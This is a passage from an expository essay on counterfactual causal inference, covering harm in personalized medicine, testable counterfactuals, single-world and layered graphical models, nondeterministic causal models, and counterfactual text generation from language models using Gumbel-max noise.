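*Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (Sarvet and Stensrud, 2024) proves that combined data show that a treatment harms some individuals exactly when they show that it raises average mortality among those who want it or among those who don't. This answers Mueller and Pearl's claim that we need counterfactual analysis to detect such harm. But it doesn't make the two approaches equivalent for decisions. In our hospital, the drug raises the average recovery rate in both groups and the lower bound on harm is zero, so neither analysis detects any harm, but a doctor with w=2 still has to decide what to do about the harm that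 the data don't rule out.

The most practical objection is that people in trials differ from people outside them. The subtraction works only if both sets of data describe the same kind of patient, and if a patient who wants the drug does equally well whether she chose it or a trial assigned it to her. Dawid and Senn cite the TARGET study of arthritis drugs, which had two parts with nearly identical designs. Patients on the same drug, lumiracoxib, had different outcomes in the two parts. A trial and ordinary records are likely to differ even more. Mueller and Pearl assume ideal studies and acknowledge that selection and placebo effects would require more elaborate methods.

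Researchers could avoid much of this problem by asking patients what they want before randomising them. The trial would then measure the effect in each group directly, without relying on a match with outside records.

### Whether extra weight for harm is coherent

Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian Roulette*, argue that counterfactual utilities can lead to absurd decisions. Suppose someone has to fire one of two guns at himself, each loaded with one bullet. One has six chambers and the other seven, so he should choose the one with seven. But suppose he gives a life saved by choosing the seven-chamber gun half as much weight as one saved by choosing the six-chamber gun. If the two outcomes are independent, there is a 14% chance that he would survive only with the seven-chamber gun and a 12% chance that he would survive only with the six-chamber gun. Half of 14% is less than 12%, so he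 would choose the six-chamber gun, even though it is more likely to kill him.

Koch and colleagues reply that the same numbers look reasonable in a courtroom. A judge can release a defendant or demand cash bail, and 83% of those released and 86% of those given bail are not rearrested. If a defendant's outcome under release is independent of their outcome under bail, bail prevents a rearrest for 14% of defendants and causes one for 12%. A judge could reasonably give more weight to the harm done by the state. This is a fair defence of the values, but the recommendation to release also depends on independence. If bail never caused a rearrest, a judge with the same values would choose bail, and the two rates are consistent with either case.

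Another worry is that the preferences could go in a circle. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, show this with three treatments and a health scale from 1 to 6, according to Koch and colleagues' account:

| Drug | Results |
|---|---|
| K | 1/6 of patients at 1, 5/6 at 4 |
| L | 1/2 at 2, 1/2 at 5 |
| M | 5/6 at 3, 1/6 at 6 |

Under any coupling, at least as many patients do better on L than on K as do better on K than on L. More do better on K than on M, and at least as many do better on M than on L. Comparing the drugs in pairs by how many patients do better on each therefore doesn't identify a best one.

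Koch and colleagues show that the circle disappears if we evaluate all three drugs together with a single utility. More generally, they prove that preferences based on expected counterfactual utility satisfy all the standard axioms, provided that we rank decisions together with the full set of potential outcomes. This answers the objection that such preferences are incoherent. The drawback is that a patient's choice between K and L can depend on how she would have done on M, even if M is not on offer.

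### What counts as harm

Even if we knew the coupling, we would still need to decide what to compare a patient's outcome with. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual Harm*, measure harm against a default action. In one example, Alice doesn't give Bob a set of golf clubs. If the default is to give him nothing, she hasn't harmed him, but if she was obliged to give him the clubs, she has. We can use a causal model to work out how Bob would have done in each case, but not to decide which default is right. *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, a rival account from 2022, also uses structural models, but under its definition an action can be harmful when the alternative would have led to a different outcome that was equally bad.

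Sarvet and Stensrud doubt that doctors use a counterfactual definition of harm. When a trial finds two treatments equally good on average, doctors may prescribe either, even though some patients would have done better on the other. Sarvet and Stensrud therefore propose an interventionist definition, under which a doctor harms a patient by choosing a treatment with a worse expected outcome, given what is known about the patient. By this definition, prescribing the hospital's drug harms nobody in any of our models, because the drug raises the recovery rate of both mild and severe patients.

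### Looking for a marker

The coupling can matter even to someone who counts only recoveries, when they are deciding what to research. Suppose a blood test could identify every patient whom the drug would harm. In model B, 80% of patients would recover if doctors withheld the drug from those patients and treated everyone else, compared with 60% if they treated everyone. In model A the test would be useless, because the drug harms nobody. Mueller and Pearl make this argument for the men in their example, where such a test would raise survival from 49% to 70%.

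Dawid answers that a patient's response type may not correspond to any measurable characteristic, in a passage Sarvet and Stensrud quote from his work with Vanessa Didelez. The share of patients harmed is an upper limit on what a test could gain, and the actual gain could be zero. Researchers can find out only by looking for a marker and testing it in a trial. If they found a perfect one, doctors could give the drug only to patients it helps, and the size of w would no longer affect whom they treat.

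## Models between interventions and full counterfactuals

Of the hospital's treated patients, 48% recovered. The share of treated patients who would have recovered without the drug is a counterfactual quantity by Pearl's convention, but it is 28% in all three models, A, B and C. A causal graphical model cannot express this quantity, and a full structural model contains more than we need to calculate it. Several kinds of model lie between the two.

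### Two ways to get 28%

We got the 28% earlier by weighting untreated patients' recovery rates by the treated patients' mix of severity (0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 20%). This is valid because the doctors' decision depends only on severity and on the noise U_X, which is independent of the noise in recovery. So among equally ill patients, those who got the drug would have recovered without it at the same rate as the untreated patients did. The effect of treatment on the treated is therefore 48 − 28 = 20 percentage points. The three models agree on this effect because the 28% combines Y_0 with the doctors' choice and does not involve Y_1.

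The second way is subtraction, as with the AI and human physicians. If nobody got the drug, 400 of the 1,000 patients would recover. The 500 patients the doctors leave untreated account for 260 of them, so the other 140 come from the 500 the doctors treat. Subtraction needs an experiment as well as the hospital records, but it doesn't require data on severity or any assumption about the noise. It works only because treatment has two values. If the doctors chose between no drug, a half dose and a full dose, subtraction would give only a combined total for the two treated groups.

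A causal graphical model contains every number in the first calculation. But as Wang and colleagues point out, we can't write the question in "do" notation. The intervention do(X=0) replaces the doctors' choice, so we can no longer condition on X=1.

### Which counterfactuals experiments can determine

Shpitser and Pearl (2012), in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*, call a counterfactual testable if we can work out its probability from the causal graph and the results of experiments. They give an algorithm that finds the formula whenever there is one:

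1. Draw a copy of the graph for each setting that the question mentions, and let the copies share their noise variables, as in a twin network.
2. Merge any copies of a variable that must be equal. Severity, for example, is the same with and without the drug.
3. Divide the variables into groups connected by shared hidden influences. The probability is then a product with one factor for each group, summed over any variables the question doesn't mention.
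4. Check each group for conflicts. If one of its members needs X=0 as an input while another needs X=1, or is X itself with an observed value of 1, the question has no answer. If there are no conflicts, each factor is the result of a single experiment.

For the share of patients who would recover with or without treatment, the two copies of recovery have the same noise, so they belong to one group. X would have to be both 0 and 1 in that group, so the algorithm fails. For the share who are treated and would have recovered untreated, X and Y_0 are in separate groups, so the algorithm succeeds. Shpitser and Pearl prove that whenever the algorithm fails, two models with the same graph and the same results in every experiment give different answers, so no other algorithm could find the answer from that information.

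A conflict can also involve two different outcomes. Suppose half of patients have a hidden trait T that affects both pain and fever, and a drug X may affect them too. In one model, patients have both symptoms if they have the trait and neither if they don't. In the other, they have both symptoms if exactly one of X and T is present, and neither otherwise. Whether we give the drug to everyone or to nobody, both models predict that half the patients have both symptoms and half have neither. But the share of patients who would have pain if treated and fever if untreated is 50% in the first model and zero in the second.

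Knowing more of the graph can remove a conflict. Suppose again that nobody records severity, and that the drug works only through its concentration in the blood. Among treated patients, 50.5% of those with a high concentration recover, as do 25.5% of those with a low one. Without the drug, 10% of these treated patients would have had a high concentration. So the share who would have recovered untreated is 0.1 × 50.5% + 0.9 × 25.5% = 28%, as before. This method would also work with three doses, where subtraction fails.

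Shpitser and Pearl offer the algorithm as a reply to Dawid's objection to untestable counterfactuals. They argue that we have to analyse counterfactuals to find out which are testable, and add that in linear models all of them are. This is a good reply to a blanket ban on counterfactuals, but they are testable in this sense only for someone who already accepts the model. Wang and colleagues note that algorithms of this kind assume the noise variables are independent, which experiments can only partly check.

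### Independence within a single world

The noise in the recovery equation determines whether a patient would recover under every combination of severity and treatment. If this noise is independent of the noise in the treatment equation, then whether doctors would treat a patient if she were severely ill is independent of whether she would recover if she were mildly ill. No experiment can check this, because nobody can make the same patient both severely and mildly ill. It is called a cross-world assumption because it relates what would happen under two conflicting settings.

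Robins proposed a weaker model in 1986, and he and Thomas Richardson later gave it a graphical form. The model includes potential outcomes for every variable but assumes independence only among those that belong to the same combination of settings. In the hospital example, three variables are independent for each severity z and treatment x: the patient's actual severity, the treatment the doctors would choose at severity z, and her recovery at severity z with treatment x.

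Shpitser, Richardson and Robins (2020), in *Multivariate Counterfactual Systems And Causal Graphical Models*, describe an experiment that could in principle test this. We would record a patient's severity and then set it to z, record the treatment the doctors choose and then set it to x, and finally record whether she recovers. In practice, we can't set severity.

The hospital has seven potential outcomes: severity itself, the doctors' choice at each of the two severities, and recovery under each of the four combinations. An unrestricted joint distribution of seven yes-or-no variables has 127 free numbers. Wang and colleagues and Shpitser and colleagues count how many are left under different assumptions:

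| Assumption | Free numbers |
|---|---|
| None | 127 |
| Given severity, treatment is independent of Y_0 and of Y_1 separately | 123 |
| Given severity, treatment is independent of the pair (Y_0, Y_1) | 121 |
| Independence within each single world | 113 |
| Independent noise variables | 19 |

The assumption in the second row is enough to get both the minister's 60% and 40% and the 28% from the records. Assuming independent noise variables adds another 104 constraints. With four yes-or-no variables instead of three, the difference between the last two rows grows from 94 to 32,423.

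These counts make independent noise look like a stronger assumption than it is. The constraints all follow from the claim that nothing hidden connects the mechanisms, so a modeller doesn't have to defend them one at a time. Shpitser and colleagues accept that the assumption is natural for a closed system, such as a simulation that draws a separate random number for each variable, but they object to making it about patients.

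### Splitting the treatment in two

Robins and Richardson draw their model as a single-world intervention graph. For an intervention on treatment, we split X into two nodes. One is the treatment that the doctors choose, and it keeps the arrows into X. The other is the value x that somebody sets, and it keeps the arrows out of X. We then relabel everything downstream of x as a potential outcome. The hospital graph becomes

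X ← Z → Y_x ← x.

D-separation works as usual, except that no path may pass through the fixed value x. Severity blocks the only path between X and Y_x, so the two are independent given severity. This is the independence that we used to get 28%, and we can read it off the graph because the doctors' choice is still there after the intervention. Wang and colleagues call the resulting formula the extended g-formula:

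P(X=x*, Z=z, Y_x=y) = P(z) P(X=x*|z) P(Y=y|X=x, z).

Here x* is the treatment the doctors choose and x is the one the patient gets. If we set x*=1 and x=0, sum over severity and divide by the share of patients treated, we get 28% again.

Y_0 and Y_1 never appear in the same graph, so we can't use one of these graphs to conclude that treatment is independent of the pair. Model D, a fourth model of the hospital, is an example where it isn't. At each level of severity, the patients whom the doctors choose to treat have model A's response types, and the others have model B's. The drug would harm none of the first group and 20% of the second. The choice of treatment is independent of Y_0 and of Y_1 taken separately, but not of the two together. Any experiment on treatment would give the same results as in models A, B and C, even if the doctors wrote down their choices first. It is hard to imagine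 how the doctors' choices could be related to how a patient's two outcomes are coupled without being related to either outcome by itself, but no data could rule this out.

### Natural direct effects

The two sides agree about ordinary interventions and about the effect on the treated. They part over natural direct effects, which measure how much of a treatment's effect bypasses some intermediate variable. Suppose a randomised trial tests a drug that fights a disease but also causes nausea, which slows recovery. Let M=1 mean that a patient has nausea, and assume that nausea and recovery have no hidden common cause. These are invented results:

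| | Without the drug | With the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Share with nausea | 20% | 60% |
| Recovery of patients without nausea | 50% | 80% |
| Recovery of patients with nausea | 30% | 40% |
| Recovery of all patients | 46% | 56% |

The manufacturer wants to know how well the drug would work if it didn't affect nausea. Let Y(x, m) be a patient's outcome if we set her treatment to x and her nausea to m, and let M_0 be the nausea she would have without the drug. The natural direct effect compares Y(1, M_0) with Y_0, her outcome without the drug. In Y(1, M_0), she gets the drug but has only the nausea she would have had anyway. Preventing all nausea would instead be an ordinary intervention, with recovery rates of 80% with the drug and 50% without it.

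Pearl's mediation formula takes the recovery rates from treated patients and weights them by how common nausea is among untreated ones:

P(Y(1, M_0)=1) = 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 40% = 72%.

The natural direct effect is therefore 72 − 46 = 26 percentage points. The drug's total effect is only 10 points because the extra nausea offsets 16 points of the direct effect.

When we multiply these numbers, we assume that M_0 is independent of Y(1, m), meaning that whether a patient would feel sick without the drug is unrelated to how she would recover on it at a given level of nausea. This holds if the noise variables are independent, but it doesn't follow from the single-world assumptions, which only make M_0 independent of Y(0, m) and M_1 independent of Y(1, m).

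Without the cross-world assumption, we can only bound the natural direct effect. Of all patients, 80% would have no nausea without the drug, and 80% would recover on the drug if we prevented nausea, so between 60% and 80% are in both groups. The other 20% would have nausea without the drug, and 40% of all patients would recover on the drug if they had nausea, so between 0% and 20% are in both of these groups. In total, between 60% and 100% of patients would recover on the drug if their nausea stayed as it would be without the drug. The natural direct effect is therefore between 14 and 54 percentage points.

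A value near either end of that range would require a hidden trait that influences nausea only off the drug and recovery only on it. A trait that influenced both under the same treatment would violate the single-world assumptions, and an experiment could detect it. Drugs do change which of a patient's traits matter, so such a trait could exist, but it is much more specific than an ordinary hidden common cause. In most such trials, I expect the true value to be closer to 26 points than to 14 or 54, although we can't confirm this from the trial itself.

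Shpitser and Pearl's algorithm classifies the question about Y(1, M_0) as testable because nausea and recovery are in separate groups. Shpitser, with Richardson and Robins, treats it as a typical example of an effect that no experiment on the graph's variables could confirm. The two papers don't contradict each other, because Shpitser and Pearl assume independent noise variables.

### Recording a choice and then overriding it

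An experiment can answer some counterfactual questions directly. In 2015, Bareinboim, Andrew Forney and Pearl introduced counterfactual randomisation, which records the value a variable would naturally have had and sets the value that its effects receive. In the hospital, the doctors would write down their decision for each patient, and then a coin flip would determine whether she gets the drug.

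Out of 1,000 patients, the doctors would choose the drug for 500, and about 250 of those would go without it because of the coin toss. About 70 of the 250, or 28%, would recover. We could compare this figure with the one we calculated from the records, and if they differed, something would be wrong with our graph.

In a more flexible version, the same variable can be set to different values for different effects. For the natural direct effect, nausea would have to respond as if the patient had not taken the drug, and recovery as if she had. Suppose the pill contains one ingredient that fights the disease and another that only causes nausea. Researchers could leave out the second and measure the recovery rate. If the rate was far from 72%, they would have evidence against the cross-world assumption. If a single ingredient does both, there may be no way to run this trial.

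Yang and Bareinboim, in *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences* (2025), conclude that an assumption is untestable because we lack the actions to test it, not because it crosses worlds. The 28% already crosses worlds, since it combines the doctors' actual choice with the outcome of the opposite choice. This settles part of the dispute. Robins and Richardson are right about experiments that only set and record the variables in the graph, and the trial of the modified pill goes beyond those. But no known procedure reveals both Y_0 and Y_1 for the same patient.

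### Five readings of one graph

Yang and Bareinboim use the two forms of counterfactual randomisation to add two layers between interventions and full counterfactuals. Layer 2.25 contains the joint distributions we could sample if all the effects of a variable had to receive the same value of it. Layer 2.5 contains those we could sample if each direct effect could receive its own value, with variables further downstream receiving a value only through the direct effects. In the example of the drug that causes nausea, the joint distribution of the doctors' choice, M_1 and Y_1 belongs to layer 2.25. If nausea doesn't affect recovery, the joint distribution of the doctors' choice, M_0 and Y_1 belongs to layer 2.5. The joint distribution of Y_0 and Y_1 belongs to neither layer.

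Each layer has its own graphical model, which consists of a graph and the constraints that its missing edges place on the distributions in that layer. With the original three rungs, this makes five models: the Bayesian network, the causal Bayesian network, CBN2.25, CBN2.5 and the counterfactual Bayesian network. Take the graph M←X→Y, where the drug influences both nausea and recovery but nausea doesn't influence recovery. The missing arrow from M to Y has a stronger meaning in each successive model:

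| Model | Meaning of the missing arrow from nausea to recovery |
|---|---|
| Bayesian network | Among patients with the same treatment, those with and without nausea recover equally often |
| Causal Bayesian network | Once we have set the treatment, setting nausea too doesn't change the recovery rate |
| CBN2.25 | This is also true within groups defined by the treatment patients would ordinarily get and their nausea under the treatment we set |
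| CBN2.5 | It is also true within groups defined by their nausea under the other treatment |
| Counterfactual Bayesian network | It is true within groups defined by any potential outcomes, including recovery |

The last row is a claim about individuals. Patients who would recover on the drug if we left their nausea alone have, by definition, a 100% recovery rate when we do so, and the rate must also be 100% when we set their nausea. Nausea therefore makes no difference to anybody's recovery. In the other four models, preventing nausea could help some patients and harm equally many.

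A graph without bidirected edges also implies that there are no hidden common causes. An ordinary Bayesian network doesn't express this separately, but the other models do:

| Model | Meaning of having no hidden common causes |
|---|---|
| Causal Bayesian network | Setting the treatment gives the same rates of nausea and recovery as observing it |
| CBN2.25 | X, M_x and Y_x are independent for each treatment x |
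| CBN2.5 | X, M_x and Y_x′ are independent, even if x and x′ are different treatments |
| Counterfactual Bayesian network | X, the pair (M_0, M_1) and the pair (Y_0, Y_1) are independent |

CBN2.25 has the same kind of independence as Robins and Richardson's model, and the counterfactual Bayesian network has the kind implied by independent noise variables. Yang and Bareinboim add a bidirected edge whenever two noise variables are dependent, so their graph for model D would have one between treatment and recovery. But Robins and Richardson's graph needs such an edge only if the two equations share a hidden cause. Yang and Bareinboim argue that dependent noise satisfies the single-world independences only for a measure-zero set of parameter values.

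Even the counterfactual Bayesian network is not a full structural model. Models A, B and C all satisfy its constraints for the hospital graph, yet they differ in how many patients the drug harms. The constraints limit how the potential outcomes of different variables are related, but they allow any coupling of Y_0 and Y_1.

### Counterfactual calculus

To derive answers from these models, Yang and Bareinboim use the counterfactual calculus that Correa and Bareinboim (2024), in *Counterfactual Graphical Models*, developed as a generalisation of Pearl's do-calculus. It has three rules:

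- **Consistency.** If a variable already has the value x, setting it to x changes nothing. A treated patient's Y_1 is therefore her actual outcome.
- **Independence.** We can add or drop information about an actual or potential outcome if it is d-separated from the outcome we are asking about, given everything else we know. To check this, we use a graph that combines the relevant parts of each world.
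- **Exclusion.** We can drop an intervention on a variable if no directed path leads from it to the outcome once we have made the other interventions.

The combined graph for the second rule contains only the ancestors of the variables in question, and it merges copies that must be equal. Twin networks keep these copies separate, so they can show a connection between variables that are independent.

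We can now derive the natural direct effect in CBN2.5. The graph has arrows X→M, M→Y and X→Y, and no bidirected edges.

1. Y(1, M_0) contains one potential outcome inside another. We remove the nesting by considering each possible value of M_0:
P(Y(1, M_0)=1) = P(Y(1, 0)=1, M_0=0) + P(Y(1, 1)=1, M_0=1).
2. Nausea and recovery have no hidden common cause, so each joint probability is a product:
P(Y(1, m)=1, M_0=m) = P(Y(1, m)=1) P(M_0=m).
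3. Treatment has no hidden common cause with either variable. By the independence and consistency rules, P(M_0=m) is P(M=m|X=0), and P(Y(1, m)=1) is P(Y=1|X=1, M=m).

The result is the mediation formula, and with the trial's numbers it gives 72% again. The second step is the one that needs CBN2.5. Nausea receives X=0 and recovery receives X=1, and the independence constraints of CBN2.25 don't cover such a mixture. (Yang and Bareinboim's text once places this query in layer 2.25, but their definitions and their table put it in layer 2.5.)

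A counterfactual Bayesian network would also give 72%, but it makes assumptions that the derivation doesn't use. One is that the pair (M_0, M_1) is independent of treatment, which we can't test because we never see both values for one patient. Yang and Bareinboim prove that we never need such assumptions for questions in the two new layers. If records and experiments determine the answer, we can derive it with the calculus using only quantities from within the layer.

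### Expressive power and testability

A model higher in the hierarchy can express more questions, but it also makes stronger assumptions, and those are harder to test. Yang and Bareinboim appeal to the philosopher Karl Popper's view that a scientific claim must be open to refutation, and recommend the lowest model that can express the question. For the questions in this section, that gives:

| Question | Lowest sufficient model | What we would need to do to check the answer directly |
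|---|---|---|
| How many treated patients recovered? | Bayesian network | Count them in the records |
| How many would recover if everyone got the drug? | Causal Bayesian network | Set the treatment |
| How many treated patients would have recovered without it? | CBN2.25 | Record the doctors' choice, then override it |
| How many would recover on the drug with only the nausea they would have had anyway? | CBN2.5 | Give nausea and recovery different values of the treatment |
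| How many would the drug harm? | Counterfactual Bayesian network | No known procedure |

A model can express a question that the available data can't answer exactly. For example, a counterfactual Bayesian network can express the last question, but without a further assumption such as monotonicity, the hospital's data only show that the answer is between 0% and 20%.

The choice of model determines which assumptions an answer depends on, and choosing a lower model doesn't deny the assumptions of a higher one. If the hospital works by equations with independent noise, its graph satisfies the constraints of all five models. Someone who doubts that the doctors' choices are independent of the pair (Y_0, Y_1) can still accept the 28%, because CBN2.25 doesn't include that assumption.

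"Testable" in this hierarchy means testable if every action is available. Yang and Bareinboim acknowledge that cost, ethics and technology rule out many actions in practice. Researchers could often test the assumptions behind the effect on the treated, because asking doctors for their choice before a coin flip is easy. They can much less often split a drug into one ingredient that causes the side effect and another that fights the disease. When they can't, using the mediation formula means relying on a cross-world assumption that they cannot check, whichever of the two highest models they adopt.

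## Mechanisms with real chance or feedback

We turned causal graphical models into structural ones by assuming that all randomness comes from noise variables whose values are fixed before anyone intervenes. We also assumed that the graph has no cycles. But some outcomes may depend on real chance, so that nothing about a patient determines in advance how she would have done without the drug. And some variables influence each other, so there is no causal order in which to sample them.

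### Outcomes that nothing settles in advance

Beckers (2024), in *Nondeterministic Causal Models*, replaces each equation with a function that can return several values. In one of his examples, a patient is certain to die without treatment but may recover with it. The function for her outcome returns only "death" if she is untreated, and both "death" and "recovery" if she is treated. Suppose she goes untreated and dies. In a structural model, her noise term determines whether she would have recovered with treatment or died anyway. In Beckers's model neither outcome is determined, and it is true only that she might have recovered and might not have.

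In the probabilistic version, each variable has a distribution given its parents, as in a causal graphical model. To find out what would have happened under an intervention, we set the chosen variable and go through the others in causal order:

- If a variable's parents all have their actual values, it keeps its actual value.
- If any parent has changed, we draw a new value from the variable's distribution given the new parent values.

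If we set X=0 for the severely ill woman who recovered on the drug, we change a parent of recovery, so we draw her outcome again, and she recovers with probability 20%. Model C gives the same probability. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* proves that, for the usual kinds of counterfactual question, the method agrees with one particular structural model, in which a variable's potential outcomes under different parent values are independent.

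Pearl's best argument for equations was that we can't define such probabilities without them. Beckers defines them from a causal graphical model, but the model must be causally complete, meaning that it leaves out no cause, even one that affects only a single variable.

This is a demanding condition. Suppose the drug works only through its concentration in the blood. By the hospital's numbers, severe patients then recover 42.5% of the time with a high concentration and 17.5% of the time with a low one. If the woman had a high concentration, she had a 10% chance of also having a high concentration without the drug. Recovery would then have the same parent values, so she would still recover. Otherwise her chance of recovery would be 17.5%, which gives 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.175, or about 26%. If she had a low concentration, the same calculation gives 94%. We then weight the two cases by how likely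 each is for a treated severe patient who recovered, which gives 29%. Leaving out the blood concentration lowers the answer from 29% to 20%, even though both models predict the same recovery rates.

### Whether to keep the noise

Beckers thinks that every variable in a model should stand for something real, and argues that noise variables sometimes can't. To illustrate, suppose that the face a die shows is the most detailed fact there is. Let Y be the number on the die, and let Z record only whether it is a six. If it isn't a six, Y is equally likely to be any number from one to five. To write Y as a function of Z and noise, we need a noise variable that picks one of these five numbers. Since the noise is independent of Z, it must also pick one when the die shows a six. There would then be five kinds of six, one that "would have been a one", another that "would have been a two", and so on,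 even though nothing about the die distinguishes them.

So a deterministic world can look random when we describe it coarsely, and there may be no real noise variable that removes the randomness. Many everyday concepts are this coarse. Beckers mentions inflation and civil war, which can be causes even though nobody has decided exactly which microscopic states count as either.

If no real noise connects a patient's outcomes with and without the drug, her recovery on it is no evidence about how she would have done without it. This is why Beckers makes the potential outcomes independent in a complete model with real chance, whereas De Lara regards the choice of coupling between them as arbitrary. Beckers also points out that Dawid suggested the same assumption in 2000 for models that include every relevant factor.

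A determinist can reply that the randomness in medical data comes from our ignorance. Beckers quotes Jin Tian and Pearl, who say that the noise includes a person's physiology, history and mental attitude. If so, the woman's recovery is evidence that she is robust, and we should use it when we ask how she would have done untreated. The determinist can also object that the die only shows Z was a bad choice of variable. Beckers answers that nobody has a criterion for good variables that doesn't assume the conclusion.

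The determinist's reply is convincing in the patients' case, even if there is some real chance in the body. We know people differ in ways the hospital doesn't record, so its model is incomplete and the interval from 0% to 50% is a better answer than 20%. Beckers accepts that complete models are hard to find in practice, and he expects his method to be most useful for systems people have built, such as computer programs.

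### What would a language model have written?

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token given the text so far, and a sampler picks one and adds it to the text. This process is ancestral sampling with a very long causal order, in which the parents of each token are all the tokens before it, including the user's prompt.

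Suppose we ask for a colour and get "blue". What would the answer have been if we had asked for the colour of an apple? To keep the example small, let there be only three possible answers:

| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Name a colour" | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| "Name the colour of an apple" | 40% | 0% | 60% |

Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that we should run the program again with the new prompt. Under his general method, changing the prompt means redrawing every token in the answer, because the prompt is a parent of each one. The actual answer "blue" therefore doesn't affect the chance of "red", which is 40%.

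The second option is to keep the noise U of an inverse-distribution sampler, which is model A's method with more than two outcomes. The tokens divide the interval from 0 to 1 in a fixed order, in proportion to their probabilities, and the sampler picks the token whose part contains U. With the order red, blue, green, the answer "blue" means that U was between 0.3 and 0.7. With the apple prompt, the sampler picks "red" if U is below 0.4 and "green" otherwise, so the chance of "red" is 0.1/0.4 = 25%. But this result depends on the order of the tokens, which is arbitrary. The chance of "red" would be 100% if "blue" came first, followed by "red", and zero if "blue" came last, after "green".

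The third option is Gumbel-max noise, which doesn't depend on the order. The sampler draws a separate noise value G for each token from the Gumbel distribution, where P(G ≤ g) = exp(−exp(−g)). It then picks the token with the largest log p + G, where p is the token's probability.

We can show that this gives the right probabilities by writing G as −log E, where E is an exponentially distributed waiting time with mean 1. The token with the largest log p + G is then the one with the smallest E/p. We can treat E/p as the token's arrival time, which is exponentially distributed with rate p. The sampler picks the token that arrives first, and because the rates add up to 1, each token arrives first with probability p.

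Suppose "blue" arrived first, at time t. "Red" and "green" each had a rate of 0.3 and hadn't arrived by then, so their values of E are 0.3t + e₁ and 0.3t + e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are new independent waiting times with mean 1. With the apple prompt, "red" arrives first if

(0.3t + e₁)/0.4 < (0.3t + e₂)/0.6,

or equivalently if e₂ > 1.5e₁ + 0.15t. This has probability 1/2.5 × 1/1.15, or about 35%.

Here is the chance of "red" with the apple prompt for each possible answer to the first one:

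| | First answer red | First answer blue | First answer green | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redraw everything | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Keep inverse-distribution noise | 100% | 25% | 0% | 40% |
| Keep Gumbel-max noise | 87% | 35% | 0% | 40% |

The last column is the same in every row, so we can't use the answers to either prompt to tell the samplers apart. They differ only in how they couple the answers to the two prompts, like models A, B and C of the hospital.

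### Keeping answers similar

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, chose Gumbel-max noise because it has a property called counterfactual stability. A different token can replace the original only if its probability has risen relative to the original token's. For example, if token A has a probability of 0.6 and B has 0.4, and the sampler picks A, it will still pick A with the same noise when the probabilities change to 0.7 and 0.3. A's score was already higher than B's, and the change raises log p for A and lowers it for B.

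An inverse-distribution sampler doesn't always have this property. Suppose a third prompt gives red, blue and green probabilities of 0%, 60% and 40%. If the first answer was "blue" and U was 0.65, the new answer is "green", even though the probability of "blue" has grown by half and that of "green" by only a third.

Chatzi and colleagues store the state of the random number generator at each step so they can reproduce the noise later. They illustrate why with hypothetical outputs from a program that says its favourite colour is blue, then adds that blue is the colour of the sea. If we replace "blue" with "purple" and redraw the rest with new noise, the next sentence might thank the user for asking. With the same noise, it might say that purple is the colour of lavender, which keeps the structure of the original. Under Beckers's method, we would keep the words before "purple", because their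 parents haven't changed, and redraw everything after it.

Beckers objects that similarity is useful for some purposes and unhelpful for others. Someone explaining an answer may look for a small change in the prompt that leads to a very different answer, and Gumbel-max noise makes such changes harder to find. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that this noise always raises the probability of the token that actually occurred, which can be misleading if the token's meaning has changed. For example, if a model answered "A" in a multiple-choice test, the noise would make "A" more likely even if we had reordered the answers.

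Beckers also shows that stability doesn't require Gumbel-max noise. We can instead exclude the tokens that stability rules out and redraw from the rest. In the apple example, the only possible tokens are "red" and "green", and stability allows both, so redrawing gives "red" 40% of the time. Gumbel-max noise gives 35%, so it must involve a further assumption, which Beckers considers unmotivated.

Computers usually generate random numbers with deterministic formulas, so the determinist is literally right about language models. Beckers replies that these details aren't part of what we mean when we ask "what if the prompt had been different?" If they were, and a program seeded its random number generator from the clock, the answer could depend on the day the program ran.

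I think the dispute is partly about which system we mean. If we mean a particular program with a particular sampler, and somebody saved the noise, we can run it again with that noise and see what it would have written, which we can't do with a patient. If we mean only the probabilities that the language model computes, there is no noise to keep, so the natural answer is to draw a new sample.

### Measuring the side effects of an edit

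Keeping the noise is most useful for comparing two versions of a program. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) changed the language model instead of the prompt and asked what a given text would have been if the changed model had produced it. If they had redrawn the noise, the texts would have differed even if the change had no effect. With the same noise, identical models produce identical texts, so any difference comes from the change.

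They didn't need to have saved the noise, because they could infer it from the text:

1. For each token, draw the winning score from its distribution.
2. Draw the scores of all the other tokens on the condition that they are lower.
3. Subtract the original language model's own contribution from each score, which leaves the noise.
4. Generate a new text with the changed version and this noise.

The first three steps are abduction, applied to one token at a time.

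In the main experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues compared original and changed versions of the language models GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b. For each comparison, they took the first five words of 500 random Wikipedia sentences and had the original model continue each opening by up to 25 tokens. The changes included editing a single fact (such as moving the Louvre from Paris to Rome), steering the model's internal calculations towards honesty or a different gender, and training the model to follow instructions.

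None of these changes should have much effect on random sentences from Wikipedia. The factual edits were the most precise, but even they changed the text by about 10–15%, measured by edit distance. The other changes had larger effects. For example, the original version called one man an Egyptian weightlifter, and the version trained to follow instructions called him a squash player, which Ravfogel and colleagues count as correcting a mistake. Small differences grow quickly because each new token changes the probabilities of all later ones.

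For 75 sentences that mentioned both the Louvre and Paris, 54.6% of the new versions after the edit put the Louvre in Rome and 45.4% still put it in Paris. Other details changed too. In one sentence, the museum's founder changed from Bernard le Gendre to Pope Hadrian.

These results show that the edits had side effects, but the size of those effects depends on the choice of noise. A different sampler with the same probabilities would couple the texts differently and could give different edit distances. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that other choices are possible, but defend theirs because it is simple and similar models have long been used in research on how people make choices.

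### Two variables that influence each other

Anxiety can keep people awake, and lack of sleep can make them anxious. Let X be a person's anxiety and Y her sleeplessness, with

X := aY + U₁

Y := bX + U₂.

Ancestral sampling can't start here, because we need Y to compute X and X to compute Y. But we can draw U₁ and U₂ first and then solve the two equations together. Substituting the second into the first gives (1 − ab)X = U₁ + aU₂. If ab ≠ 1, the only solution is

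X = (U₁ + aU₂)/(1 − ab)

Y = (U₂ + bU₁)/(1 − ab).

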